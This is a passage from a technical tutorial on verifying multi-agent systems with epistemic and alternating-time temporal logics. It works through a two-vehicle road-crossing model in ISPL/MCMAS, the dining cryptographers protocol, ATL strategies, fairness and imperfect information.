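    state : {waiting, passed, crashed};
  end Vars
  Actions = {go, wait};
  Protocol:
    state=waiting : {go, wait};
    Other : {wait};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    state=passed if state=waiting and Action=go
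                    and VehicleB.Action=wait;
    state=crashed if state=waiting and Action=go
                     and VehicleB.Action=go;
  end Evolution
end Agent

-- VehicleB: the same text with VehicleA in place of VehicleB

Evaluation
  passedA if VehicleA.state=passed;
  passedB if VehicleB.state=passed;
  crash if VehicleA.state=crashed;
end Evaluation

InitStates
  VehicleA.state=waiting and VehicleB.state=waiting;
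end InitStates

Formulae
  AG !crash;
  EF (passedA and passedB);
  EF K(VehicleA, passedB);
end Formulae
```

The `Evolution` section defines the local transition function, and a vehicle's state does not change when none of the conditions holds. `Other` covers the local states that the earlier lines of the protocol leave out. The vehicles have long names partly because ISPL reserves the letter `A` for the path quantifier.

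The last formula asks whether vehicle a can ever come to know that b has passed. In this program it cannot. When b crosses, a's local state is "waiting" both before and after, so a learns nothing. If a has a camera pointed at the junction, the model should include it. One way is to add an environment with a variable that records b's crossing:

```
Agent Environment
  Vars:
    bPassed : boolean;
  end Vars
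  Actions = {none};
  Protocol:
    Other : {none};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    bPassed=true if VehicleA.Action=wait
                    and VehicleB.Action=go;
  end Evolution
end Agent
```

The engineer also writes `Lobsvars = {bPassed};` at the top of VehicleA, which lets vehicle a read the variable, and sets `bPassed` to false in the initial state. Vehicle b still can't see whether vehicle a has passed. The system still has five reachable states, but vehicle a can now tell s0 from s2.

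Vehicle a's protocol can now allow a to go only when bPassed is true. The reachable states then shrink to s0, s2 and s3, and AG ¬crash becomes true. Without the camera, no protocol could implement this rule. A protocol assigns actions to local states, and a's local state would be the same before and after b passed, so a protocol that allowed a to go after b had passed would also allow it to go before.

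### What an agent knows

In an interpreted system, the states that agent i cannot distinguish from a global state g are the reachable global states g′ with lᵢ(g′) = lᵢ(g), so i knows f in g if f is true in all of them. In the notation of ISPL, this is K(i, f). In the program without the camera, the local states of a sort the five global states into three groups:

- waiting: s0 and s2;
- passed: s1 and s3;
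- crashed: s4.

Agent a has the same local state in s2, where b has passed, as in s0, where b has not, so K(a, passedB) is false in s2. A checker computes the answer for all states together. It takes the states where passedB is false (s0, s1 and s4), adds every state that a cannot tell apart from one of them (s2 and s3), and removes the result from the set of reachable states. No states remain, so a never knows that b has passed. With the camera, a can tell all five states apart, so in s2 and s3 it knows that b has passed.

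Because the definition considers only reachable states, a knows in s4 that b has crashed, although a's local state records only its own crash. If the definition covered all nine combinations, a would not know this, because (crashed, waiting) would also be consistent with a's local state.

For the same reason, changing one agent's protocol can change what another agent knows. If a's protocol lets it go only after b has passed, s0 is the only reachable state in which b is waiting. While b waits, it therefore knows that a has not passed, even without a camera.

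This kind of knowledge is always true, since g is one of the states that the definition covers. Halpern and Moses stress that a processor need not be aware of what it knows in this sense, or do any computation to obtain it. The definition describes the information in the local state, and an agent with limited computing power might never extract that information.

### What a group knows

Halpern and Moses distinguish several ways a group can know something. ISPL has operators for three of them, and the crossing without the camera is a large enough example to show how they differ.

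| Kind of knowledge | ISPL | The group knows f in g if f is true in | Example for the group {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | DK | every reachable state in which all members have the same local states as in g | in s3, that both have passed |
| Everyone knows | GK | every reachable state that at least one member cannot tell apart from g | in s0, that they have not both passed |
| Common | GCK | every state at the end of a chain of such indistinguishable states, starting from g | in s0, that no crash has happened |

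In s3, each vehicle knows only that it has passed, and the two would have to pool their information to learn that both have. In s0, each vehicle knows that they have not both passed, because it knows that it is still waiting. But this is not common knowledge. Vehicle a cannot tell s0 from s2, and in s2, vehicle b cannot tell s2 from s3, where both have passed. So in s0, a does not know that b knows. No chain of such indistinguishable states leads from s0 to s4, so the absence of a crash is common knowledge.

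The muddy children puzzle, which Halpern and Moses use as their first example, shows that such differences can affect what agents do. Each child can see mud on the others' foreheads but not on its own. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy. At first, everyone says no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes at once, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time.

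All the children could already see that someone was muddy, but without the announcement neither Alice nor Bob could ever have answered yes. Before the announcement, Alice thought it possible that Bob was the only muddy child. In that case he would have seen no mud, so she didn't know that he knew someone was muddy. The public announcement made the fact common knowledge. If the father had told each child privately, without the others noticing, it would not have helped.

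Halpern and Moses prove that processors cannot attain common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed, and that they need it for actions they must all perform at the same moment. In an example from Imperial College London's MCMAS manual, the environment is a channel that may drop any message. A sender repeats a bit until it receives an acknowledgement, and a receiver that has the bit keeps acknowledging it. Of the 48 combinations of local states, 18 are reachable. MCMAS confirms that once an acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit.

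The receiver, though, never knows whether an acknowledgement arrived. It must consider it possible that the sender has received none, and in that case the sender must consider it possible that the receiver does not have the bit. The bit is therefore not common knowledge, and more rounds of acknowledgements would only add further levels of one agent knowing what the other knows. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a different definition of common knowledge, which supports the same analyses in changing settings where the traditional kind does not arise.

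### The dining cryptographers

Some requirements say that an agent must not know something. The standard example is the dining cryptographers protocol, which David Chaum devised for anonymous broadcasting. Three cryptographers at dinner learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) is paying the bill anonymously. They want to find out whether the NSA is paying, but if one of them is, the other two should not learn who.

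Each cryptographer tosses a coin that only they and the neighbour on their right can see. Everyone therefore sees two coins, and says aloud whether the two show the same side or different sides. If one of the cryptographers is paying, that person says the opposite of what they see. An odd number of "different" announcements means that a cryptographer is paying, and an even number means that the NSA is. Van der Meyden (2016), in *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence*, writes the protocol as three steps for each cryptographer i, roughly as follows:

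```
coin[i]   := random bit
left[i+1] := coin[i]
say[i]    := paid[i] xor coin[i] xor left[i]
```

The operator xor gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Two people see each coin, so combining the three announcements with xor includes each coin twice, and the coins cancel out. The result is paid[1] xor paid[2] xor paid[3], which is 1 exactly when a cryptographer is paying.

The manual's model has 32 initial states, which are the eight results of the coin tosses for each of the four possible payers. For cryptographer 1, the requirement is

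(odd ∧ ¬paid1) → K(1, paid2 ∨ paid3) ∧ ¬K(1, paid2) ∧ ¬K(1, paid3).

If the number of "different" announcements is odd and cryptographer 1 did not pay, then 1 knows that one of the others did, but not which, because 1 cannot see the coin that 2 and 3 share. For any state in which 2 paid, there is an otherwise identical state in which 3 paid and that coin is turned over. Changing the coin reverses the announcements of both 2 and 3, and changing the payer reverses them again, so both announcements stay the same. Cryptographer 1 therefore sees and hears the same things in both states.

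*Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) extends this kind of check to systems that run the protocol for many rounds, and includes requirements about what agents know of each other's knowledge.

### What to put in a local state

Whether a formula about knowledge holds in the model depends on what the engineer puts in the local states. A secrecy requirement can wrongly pass if a local state omits information that the real agent has, because the agent in the model then knows too little. A requirement that an agent know something, such as "a knows that b has passed", can wrongly pass if the local state includes information that the real agent lacks.

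The dining cryptographers example shows how easily the first mistake could happen. In the model that Lomuscio and Penczek describe, a cryptographer's local state records whether the two visible coins match, whether this cryptographer paid, and whether the number of "different" announcements is odd or even. It does not record who announced what. This omission is harmless for Chaum's protocol, since the argument above holds even for someone who remembers every announcement. But suppose all three coins are faulty and always land heads. Then only the payer says "different", and everyone can hear who it is. In the model, cryptographer 1 still knows only the parity of the announcements, which is odd whether 2 or 3 paid, so the privacy formula is still true. Van der Meyden avoids the problem by including all the announcements in the variables that each cryptographer observes.

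The engineer also chooses how much of the past each local state records. The definition of knowledge above uses only the present local state, so an agent remembers an event only if that state still contains information about it. Even with the camera, vehicle a cannot tell in s3 whether it crossed first or second, because both orders lead to the same state. If a requirement depends on the order, the engineer must add a variable for it, and each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of local states.

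The alternative is perfect recall, where an agent remembers everything it has observed. Halpern and Moses often use this version because no other interpretation based on what a processor has observed gives it more knowledge of the basic facts. Perfect recall would not help vehicle a in the program without the camera, since a long series of "waiting" fits both a run in which b crosses and one in which it doesn't. By Jamroga's account, checking a CTL formula with knowledge operators normally takes time proportional to the model's size times the formula's length. With perfect recall, the time can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, and if the formula also contains common knowledge, no algorithm can decide the problem in general. Van der Meyden can use perfect recall for the cryptographers partly because their protocol stops after three steps.

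ISPL prevents some leaks of information. An agent's protocol and transition function cannot refer to another agent's variables, except those that the environment makes visible. Lomuscio and Raimondi use a looser definition, in which every agent's transition function can depend on the environment's whole local state, so a careless engineer could copy the result of a hidden coin toss into a cryptographer's local state. Actions can still leak information in ISPL, because all agents can see them. If an engineer modelled a coin toss as a choice between the actions "heads" and "tails", any cryptographer's transition function could record the result. The manual's model instead sets the results of the tosses in the initial states.

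A leak of this kind produces no error message. The engineer can test for leaks by adding formulas that should be false, such as EF K(VehicleA, passedB) in the program without the camera. If the checker reports that such a formula is true, an agent has information it should not have.

### Errors in protocols and transitions

Suppose the engineer forgets the line `Other : {wait};` in the program for the crossing. A vehicle that has passed then has no action. Since a joint action needs one action from each agent, the system stops, and b cannot cross even though the road is clear. State s1 now has no successor, which breaks the rule that every path is infinite. EF(passedA ∧ passedB) becomes false, which might alert the engineer. But some absurd formulas become true, such as AG(passedA → AF crash), which means that once a has passed, a crash is inevitable. No infinite path starts in s1, so any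 claim about all paths from s1 is trivially true. MCMAS searches for such deadlocks when the user adds the option -k, and if the user also adds -c, it prints a run that leads to one.

A system can also be stuck without a deadlock in this sense. If both vehicles have cameras and each follows the individually sensible rule of going only after the other has passed, both wait forever. AG ¬crash is true, and -k finds no deadlock because waiting counts as a step from s0 back to s0. Only the requirement that both may eventually pass fails, so it is worth checking alongside the safety requirement. *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems with Petri nets* (2025) studies agents that do not all move in step and finds that badly coordinated decisions can cause deadlocks that stay hidden when the model synchronises the agents on shared transitions.

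ISPL can interpret the lines in an Evolution section in two ways, and confusing them can add behaviour the engineer didn't intend. Under the default, MultiAssignment, each line is an alternative. If the conditions of two lines hold at once, only one of the lines takes effect, and the variables it doesn't assign keep their values. Under SingleAssignment, lines that change different variables take effect together. The manual gives a small program in which a formula is true under the default but false under SingleAssignment.

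The same mistake is possible in the crossing model. Instead of using an environment, the engineer might add a private variable to vehicle a, with the line `sawB=true if VehicleB.Action=go;`. When both vehicles go, this line and the line for crashing both apply. Under the default, a may set sawB and remain waiting while b crashes, and it can then drive on unharmed. MCMAS would report seven reachable states instead of five. On a model this small, the engineer can find the cause by stepping through the model in the tool's interactive mode, which lists the joint actions available in each state. Adding `Action=wait` to the condition for setting sawB fixes the problem.

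Every integer variable in ISPL has a lower and an upper bound. If vehicle a counts the turns it has waited in a variable that runs from 0 to 3, the fourth turn takes the count past its upper bound. MCMAS then replaces the count with some value inside the range and continues, so any verdict that depends on it may be wrong. The option -a searches for a reachable state in which a variable can go out of bounds.

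## Describing what agents can force

The formulas in the ISPL program for the crossing describe which runs exist and what a vehicle knows. They don't depend on which vehicle takes which action, although the program records this. An engineer who wants to know what a vehicle can bring about, whatever the other one does, has to treat the model as a game. The game gives an exact definition to the ATL formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ f, which means that the coalition C can force f.

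### The concurrent game structure

Alur and colleagues interpret ATL over concurrent game structures. They call the agents players and the actions moves, and they define such a structure as a tuple ⟨k, Q, Π, π, d, δ⟩, where

- k ≥ 1 is the number of players;
- Q is a finite set of states;
- Π is a finite set of propositions, and π(q) ⊆ Π contains the ones that are true in state q;
- dₐ(q) ≥ 1 is the number of moves that player a has in state q;
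- δ(q, j₁, …, jₖ) is the state that follows q when player 1 makes move j₁, player 2 makes move j₂, and so on.

Every player has at least one move in every state, and each joint action leads to exactly one next state, so nothing happens by chance. If b's brakes sometimes fail, the engineer can add a third player that controls when they fail. Any guarantee for a must then hold even if the brakes fail at the worst possible moment.

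The crossing needs two players. In the last column below, a's move comes first.

| State | a's moves | b's moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, both waiting | go, wait | go, wait | (wait, wait): s0; (go, wait): s1; (wait, go): s2; (go, go): s4 |
| s1, only a has passed | wait | go, wait | (wait, wait): s1; (wait, go): s3 |
| s2, only b has passed | go, wait | wait | (wait, wait): s2; (go, wait): s3 |
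| s3, both have passed | wait | wait | (wait, wait): s3 |
| s4, crash | wait | wait | (wait, wait): s4 |

### What an ATL formula means

A strategy for player a maps each history, the sequence of states so far, to one of a's moves in the current state. This definition assumes that players see the whole state and remember all earlier states, and dropping either assumption changes the logic considerably.

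Let F_C contain one strategy for each member of C. The set out(q, F_C) consists of all paths from q on which the members of C follow these strategies while the other players make any moves they have. In ATL, exactly one temporal operator follows each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩:

- q ⊨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X f if there is an F_C such that, for every λ in out(q, F_C), f holds at λ[1];
- q ⊨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G f if there is an F_C such that, for every λ in out(q, F_C), f holds at λ[i] for all i ≥ 0;
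- q ⊨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(f U g) if there is an F_C such that, for every λ in out(q, F_C), there is an i ≥ 0 such that g holds at λ[i] and f holds at λ[j] for all j < i.

As in CTL, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F f stands for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(true U f). The coalition commits to its strategies first, and those strategies must succeed on every path that the other agents can produce, including those where the others happen to guess the coalition's moves correctly.

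CTL's E and A correspond to the full and the empty coalition under this definition. If C contains every player, their strategies determine a single path. This can be any path of the model, because a strategy may depend on the history and so can leave the same state differently on a second visit. If C is empty, every path is an outcome. A Kripke structure has only one player (k = 1), so these are its only coalitions, and ATL over Kripke structures is just CTL.

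At the crossing, vehicles a and b together can force both to pass, so ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩F(passedA ∧ passedB) is true in s0. For example, a can go while b waits, and then b can go. Vehicle a alone can avoid a crash by waiting forever, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬crash is also true. But ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F passedA is false, because b may wait as long as a waits and then go at the same moment as a.

Vehicle b cannot keep a from passing either, so ⟨⟨b⟩⟩G ¬passedA is also false. If b's strategy is to go at some point while both are waiting, a might wait at that moment and cross afterwards. If b's strategy is never to go, a can go. So neither vehicle controls whether a gets across. Alur and colleagues write ⟦C⟧f for "C cannot prevent f". This is weaker than saying that the other players can force f, except in games where players take turns. In those games, either C can prevent f or the others can force it.

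### Computing the answer

Model checkers for CTL search backwards through the transitions. The algorithm for ATL has the same structure but takes a different backward step. For a coalition C and a set of states T, it computes Pre(C, T), the set of states in which C can choose moves that lead into T whatever moves the others make.

```
states where C can force F p:      states where C can force G p:
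  T := states where p is true        T := states where p is true
  repeat                             repeat
    T := T ∪ Pre(C, T)                 T := T ∩ Pre(C, T)
  until T stops changing             until T stops changing
```

The final T is called a fixpoint, because another round would leave it unchanged.

For ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F passedA, T starts as {s1, s3}, where s1 is the state in which only a has passed and s3 the state in which both have. In s2, a can go and b can only wait, which leads to s3, so s2 joins T. The start state s0 does not join, because if a goes, b can go too and cause a crash, and if a waits, b can wait too and keep the game in s0. In the next round, T is {s1, s2, s3}. If a waits in s0 and b goes, the game now enters T, but b can still wait, so s0 stays out. The crash state s4 also stays out, because it leads only to itself. T does not change in this round, so the computation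 ends without s0 in T. A search for EF passedA would have added s0 in the first round, because one arrow from s0 to s1 is enough.

For ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬crash, T starts as {s0, s1, s2, s3}. Agent a can wait in s0, which ensures that the next state is s0 or s2, and no move from the other three states leads to a crash. The first round therefore removes no states from T, so the formula is true in all four.

The computation also produces a strategy. Each state joins T, or stays in it, because of some combination of moves by C, and C can make those moves each time it reaches the state. The strategy therefore depends only on the current state. For ATL formulas, a coalition that sees the whole state can force no more by remembering earlier states.

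Computing Pre from scratch in every round would examine the same transitions repeatedly. Alur and colleagues avoid this by inserting nodes between each state and its successors, one for each combination of moves that C can make there. For the coalition containing only a, the crossing gets seven such nodes. C picks a node, and then the other players pick the next state from that node's successors. A program builds a set of states and nodes by working backwards from the goal. It adds a state once one of the state's nodes is in the set, and a node once all of the node's successors are. If it tracks how many successors each node is still missing, it needs to examine each transition only once. Checking a formula of length ℓ on a game with m transitions thus takes time O(m·ℓ), the same bound as for CTL.

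However, m counts joint actions, so it can exceed n², the maximum number of transitions in a Kripke structure with n states. Ten vehicles waiting at a junction, each with two possible moves, produce 1,024 transitions from a single state. The bound also assumes that the whole game is written out, but a short program can describe an enormous game.

ATL cannot directly require one strategy to do two things at once. ATL\* can, since it allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, as in

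⟨⟨a⟩⟩(G ¬crash ∧ (F passedB → F passedA)).

This means that agent a has a single strategy that avoids every crash and gets a across if b ever crosses. It is true in s0, because a can wait until b has passed and then go.

Model checking for ATL\* is 2EXPTIME-complete, like module checking for CTL\*. The checker translates the LTL formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a path and decides whether the formula is true of it. For CTL\*, the automaton may guess how the path will continue. A coalition has to choose its moves before it knows what the others will do, so the automaton for ATL\* cannot rely on guesses and may need a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length. No algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in general, because ATL\* model checking includes the problem of deciding whether any system could meet a given LTL specification for every possible input.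 For formulas of a fixed size, the time is polynomial in the size of the game. *ATL\*AS* (2025) presents an automata-based tool for full ATL\*.

### Building from local parts or stating the game directly

An interpreted system determines a concurrent game structure if each agent's next local state is a function of its current local state and the joint action. The agents are the players, their protocols give the available moves, and their local transition functions together define δ. The environment, if the model has one, is also a player. When it has real choices, ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩ no longer means the same as E, because the vehicles must succeed whatever the environment does.

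To go the other way, the engineer can give every agent the whole global state as its local state, take the protocol from d, and use a copy of δ as each local transition function. The resulting system has the same reachable behaviour, but it repeats the same table for every agent and assumes that every agent sees the whole state. A concurrent game structure does not record whether agent a has a camera, so the engineer must add that information separately. The first conversion loses this information unless the engineer records which states each agent can tell apart.

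Goranko and Jamroga (2004), in *Comparing Semantics of Logics for Multi-agent Systems*, systematically compared several game models, relating concurrent game structures and alternating transition systems to models that list the sets of states each coalition can force. They also translated a logic that combines ATL with knowledge into ATL. With full information, then, the choice among these game models is mostly a matter of convenience.

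Local descriptions are easier to maintain. To add a third vehicle, the engineer writes one more agent and adjusts the conditions for a crash, whereas a global table would need eight entries for the start state alone. Global games are easier to reason about and suit rules that don't belong to any one agent. In the matching game, for example, the outcome depends equally on both players, so an interpreted system would have to put the outcome in the environment or copy it into both agents.

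Some languages for local descriptions are also too restrictive for the crossing. In a Moore synchronous game, as Alur and colleagues define it, each player chooses its own next local state. The choice may depend on everyone's present local state but not on the moves the others are making. The crossing as it stands isn't such a game, because when a goes, b's move determines whether a's next local state is "passed" or "crashed". To make it one, the engineer could add a local state "in the junction", which each vehicle enters by its own choice, and let two vehicles that are both there crash one step later.

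### Timing and fairness

At the crossing, both vehicles move in every step, and neither sees the other's move in advance. Other systems need other timing. In a turn-based synchronous game, only one player has a choice in each state. Alur and colleagues' example is a train that asks a controller for permission to enter a gate. The train can stay outside or make a request, and the controller can then grant it, deny it or delay. If the controller grants it, the train can enter or give up the permission. Whenever the train is outside without permission, the controller can keep it out for ever:

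⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((outside ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G outside).

The controller cannot force the train to enter, however.

In a turn-based asynchronous game, an extra player called the scheduler picks one of the others at each step, and that player alone determines the next state. This suits processes that share a processor, but not the crossing, which has no traffic light to make the vehicles take turns. If only one vehicle acts at a time, the two never enter the junction together, so s4 becomes unreachable and vehicle a can force its own passage as long as the scheduler eventually picks it.

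The condition that the scheduler eventually picks everyone is a fairness constraint. Alur and colleagues attach each constraint to a player and to certain of that player's moves. Under weak fairness, a player who has such a move continuously from some point on must make it infinitely often. Under strong fairness, the player must do so even if the move is only available infinitely often. In the train example, the train cannot force its way through the gate on its own, because the controller may always refuse. If the controller must be strongly fair about granting requests, the train will eventually get in if it keeps asking. Weak fairness doesn't guarantee this, because each denial sends the train back outside, so the option of granting is never continuously available.

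Fairness can change both verdicts about vehicle a. If b must be weakly fair about going from s0, it cannot wait there forever, so a can wait until b has passed and then cross. This makes ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F passedA true. Suppose the engineer imposes the same constraint on a. In Alur and colleagues' version of ATL with fairness, the coalition's own strategies must also be fair, so a's strategy cannot be to wait forever if b might wait forever too. Vehicle a then has to go at some point, and b may go at the same moment, so a can no longer guarantee that there is no crash.

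These constraints also make checking harder. With w weak constraints, the time rises to O(m²·w³·ℓ), which is still polynomial, but with strong constraints the problem is PSPACE-complete.

### Missing moves and false guarantees

A result of the form ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ f holds only against the moves that the engineer gives the other players. Suppose the engineer assumes that no driver would sit at an empty junction, and gives b only the move "go" in s0. Vehicle a can then wait for one step, during which b must cross, and go next. The checker reports that ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F passedA is true. On a real road, b's driver may be asleep and never go, in which case a waits for ever.

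Simple tests would not reveal the mistake, because the model still contains a crash when both agents go at once, and EF(passedA ∧ passedB) is still true. A weak-fairness constraint on b would also have made ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F passedA true, but it would have made the assumption explicit, so a reviewer could object to it.

Removing a move from a player outside C can only shrink the set of paths that C must account for, so it never destroys a guarantee for C but may create a false one. Removing a move from a member of C can only hide an ability that C has. An engineer who is unsure whether an opponent has a move should therefore include it, because a guarantee that holds against the stronger opponent also holds against the weaker one.

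The missing move may also be a reaction to another agent's move. Alur and colleagues describe a process that controls a variable x, in an environment that controls a variable y. In one version, the environment sets y to true or false regardless of the process's current move, which gives it two moves. In the other, it can also set y to the new value of x or to the opposite of that value, which gives it four. Both versions have the same runs, but only in the second can the environment keep x and y equal forever.

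The crossing changes in the same way if b's driver is quick enough to react to a's move in s0 by doing the opposite. Vehicle b can then force its own passage without risk, as in the model that split each step in two, but here the states and arrows stay the same. Leaving out such reactions is most serious in security work, where the requirement is often that an attacker *cannot* force something. A model that omits the attacker's reactions can wrongly confirm such a requirement, and comparing its runs with the real system's won't expose the mistake.

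### Strategies for asynchronous agents

Robots in a factory usually have no common clock. In models of such systems, each agent performs private events at its own pace, while a shared event occurs only when all the agents involved select it. Logicians had long used these models for temporal properties when Jamroga, Penczek and others defined ATL\* over them in 2018. *Strategic Abilities of Asynchronous Agents* (Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk, 2020) showed that this definition gave some strange results.

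One of their examples concerns a conference during an epidemic. The steering chair either gives up the conference or signals the general chair to proceed, which opens it. The general chair and the organising chair then decide together whether to hold it on site or online. These two cannot prevent the steering chair from having it opened. But if the general chair selects "on site" and the organising chair selects "online", their choices conflict once the conference opens, and the run ends there. The definition covered only infinite runs, so it excluded this one. The only run left was the one in which the steering chair gives up, so under that definition the two chairs could keep the conference from opening. As with a missing move, the guarantee is false because the model's outcomes omit a run that can occur.

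The fix is to add a silent step that leaves the state unchanged and occurs whenever the agents' selections block each other. The blocked run then continues forever in the open state, and the false guarantee disappears. But this makes most "eventually" goals unreachable, because an opponent can often block the system by refusing to cooperate. Jamroga and colleagues therefore define an optional condition, opponent-reactiveness, that requires the agents outside the coalition to let the system proceed whenever they can.

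This condition can also produce results that seem to contradict each other. Under it, the general chair and the steering chair can force an on-site meeting, with its high risk of infection, because the organising chair has to go along with them. Yet the organising chair alone can force the risk to stay low by selecting "online", because the other two then have to go along. Each result rests on a different assumption about who gives way, so an engineer would be wrong to combine them in one argument.

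In another example, a voter and a ballot machine share the events "vote for a", "vote for b" and "send". In the 2018 definition, a strategy picks one event in each local state. The machine stays in the same local state while the voter chooses and then sends, so it can't take part in both steps, and the two cannot complete a vote even together. With reactive opponents, the machine can even force the voter to vote for a. Jamroga and colleagues solve both problems by letting a strategy select a set of events. The machine's only option is the set of all three, so it accepts whatever the voter does. The two can then complete a vote for a together, and the machine alone can no longer force one.

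The definition of fairness also had to change. The earlier definition removed runs that forever ignore an agent whose event the model allows. In a blocked run, the model always allows some event that the agents' strategies exclude, so the definition removed every blocked run and brought back the original problem. The new definition considers only events that are possible under the given strategy.

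### Changing the moves

In a concurrent game structure, the available moves can differ from state to state, but the rules are fixed. If the rules change during play, the engineer can record the changes in the state. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) does this for games in which one player travels through a graph while another removes its edges. Each state describes the whole game, including the traveller's position and the remaining edges. A "skip" action lets one player wait while the other moves, so the same format covers both turn-based and simultaneous play. The number of states can be very large, because a graph with twenty edges has about a million possible sets of remaining edges.

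Other recent logics put the change into the formula. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, extend ATL with operators that grant actions to agents or revoke them. In their logic, ATL-D, the effect of a rule that b must give way at the crossing is

[¬passedA : go → {b}]⁻ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F passedA.

This means that if b loses the action "go" in every state where a has not passed, a can force its own passage. It is true in s0. The careless omission above made the same kind of change to the model, but here the change is part of the requirement, and the original model stays intact.

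In an example for ATL-D, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circular route to a man named Bob. The tank moves only if both robots go the same way, and one of them cannot go right, so they have to go left past a warm balcony. If that robot gains the action "right", they can reach Bob in one step. To allow this, the model must specify from the start the result of every joint action, including those the agents can't yet perform. An agent also never loses its last action, since the game would then have no next state. ATL-D can express properties that ATL cannot, but checking it still takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some update of bounded size would make a formula true is NP-complete.

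*Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Logic for ATL Model Building (LAMB), which goes further by letting formulas redirect a transition, add a state or change which propositions are true in a state. An engineer could model automatic brakes at the crossing by redirecting (go, go) so that it leads back to s0 instead of to the crash. A crash would then be impossible, but agent a still could not force its own passage, because b could go every time a does. Checking a LAMB formula also takes only polynomial time, although LAMB is strictly more expressive than ATL.

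### Adding time and quantities

ATL can express that *a* will eventually pass, but not how soon. In timed ATL, the engineer can require that a coalition reach its goal within k time units. *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (2025) gives an algorithm for checking such requirements. There are also probabilistic versions of ATL. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) builds one from the asynchronous form of ATL\* and applies it to rockets.

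*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) adds requirements on long-run averages. Each state carries numerical weights, such as energy used or goods delivered, and the coalition needs one strategy that achieves a temporal goal and keeps the average weights above given thresholds. Checking the goal and the averages separately is not enough, because each might require a different strategy.

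In Najib's main example, two warehouse robots deliver pallets from a left and a right loading bay, and both bays need service infinitely often. A delivery earns 4 points for its bay. If other traffic blocks the aisle or the robots pick different bays, they enter a recovery state in which each bay loses 1 point, after which the aisle is clear for their next attempt. Suppose the traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can. If the robots alternate between the bays, they repeat a six-step cycle: staging area, recovery, left delivery, staging area, recovery, right delivery. Each bay earns 4 − 2 = 2 points per cycle, an average of 1/3 per step. The robots cannot guarantee both bays more than this, because every delivery takes at least three steps and, after subtracting the 2 points lost in recovery, adds at most 2 points to the bays' combined total.

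With a threshold on a single quantity, checking this logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, no harder than checking ATL\*. However, memory matters more than it does in ATL. In the warehouse, no strategy that depends only on the current state keeps both bays in service. If the robots always choose the same bay in the staging area, the traffic can leave the aisle clear, and they never serve the other bay. If they always choose different bays there, they make every delivery from the recovery state, where their fixed choice serves at most one bay. A controller that remembers which bay it served last can keep both in service.

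## Limiting what agents see and remember

In ATL, a strategy may depend on anything in the current state, including facts that the agent cannot observe. At the crossing, one strategy for vehicle a is to wait until b has passed and then go. This avoids every crash and gets a across if b ever crosses. The strategy exists as a mathematical function, but without a camera, a cannot follow it because a cannot tell when b has passed. If a waits for some number of steps and then goes, b may go at the same step, and they crash. If a never goes, b may cross while a does not.

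### Strategies that an agent can follow

One might try to fix this by keeping ATL's strategies and adding the knowledge operator K to the formulas, which gives alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL). Suppose a barrier blocks vehicle a's road. A guard sets a hidden switch to left or right, and vehicle a then presses a left or right button. The barrier opens if the button matches the switch and locks for good if it doesn't.

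Before the guard sets the switch, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open is true, because "press the button that matches the switch" counts as a strategy. K(a, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open) is also true, because agent a knows exactly which state the system is in at that moment. So in ATEL, agent a can open the barrier and knows that it can, although it can really only guess which button to press. Jamroga makes the same point with a robber who doesn't know the code of a bank vault, an example he credits to Schobbens.

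Most logicians therefore restrict the strategies themselves. They add to the concurrent game structure a relation ~ₐ for each agent a, where q ~ₐ q′ means that a cannot tell state q from state q′. A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in situations that the agent cannot tell apart:

- A strategy sₐ without memory maps states to actions. It is uniform if sₐ(q) = sₐ(q′) whenever q ~ₐ q′.
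- A strategy with memory maps histories to actions. Agent a cannot tell two histories apart if they have the same length and a cannot tell their states apart at any position. The strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action after any two such histories.

An agent must also have the same moves in states it cannot tell apart, since otherwise it could distinguish them by the moves available. Interpreted systems meet this condition automatically, because a protocol assigns actions to local states. In a coalition, each member's strategy must be uniform across the states that member itself cannot tell apart. The members choose their strategies together but do not share what they see afterwards.

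### The four cases at the crossing

Agents may see the whole state of the system or only part of it, and they may or may not remember past states, which gives four versions of ATL. Logicians label each version with two letters, using I for perfect information or i for imperfect information, and R for perfect recall or r for no recall.

Suppose that each vehicle sees only its own status. Vehicle a then cannot tell s0 from s2, and b cannot tell s0 from s1. Their joint task is to get both across, ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩F(passedA ∧ passedB). A vehicle has a choice only while it is waiting, so without memory it has just two uniform strategies, to go whenever it is waiting or never to go. All four pairs fail:

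| a, while waiting | b, while waiting | What happens from s0 |
|---|---|---|
| go | go | they crash at the first step |
| go | wait | a passes, and b waits forever |
| wait | go | b passes, and a waits forever |
| wait | wait | both wait forever |

With memory, the vehicles succeed. Vehicle a goes at the first step, and vehicle b waits one step and then goes. Vehicle b's observations would still be the same if a had stayed put, so memory helps b only by letting it count steps.

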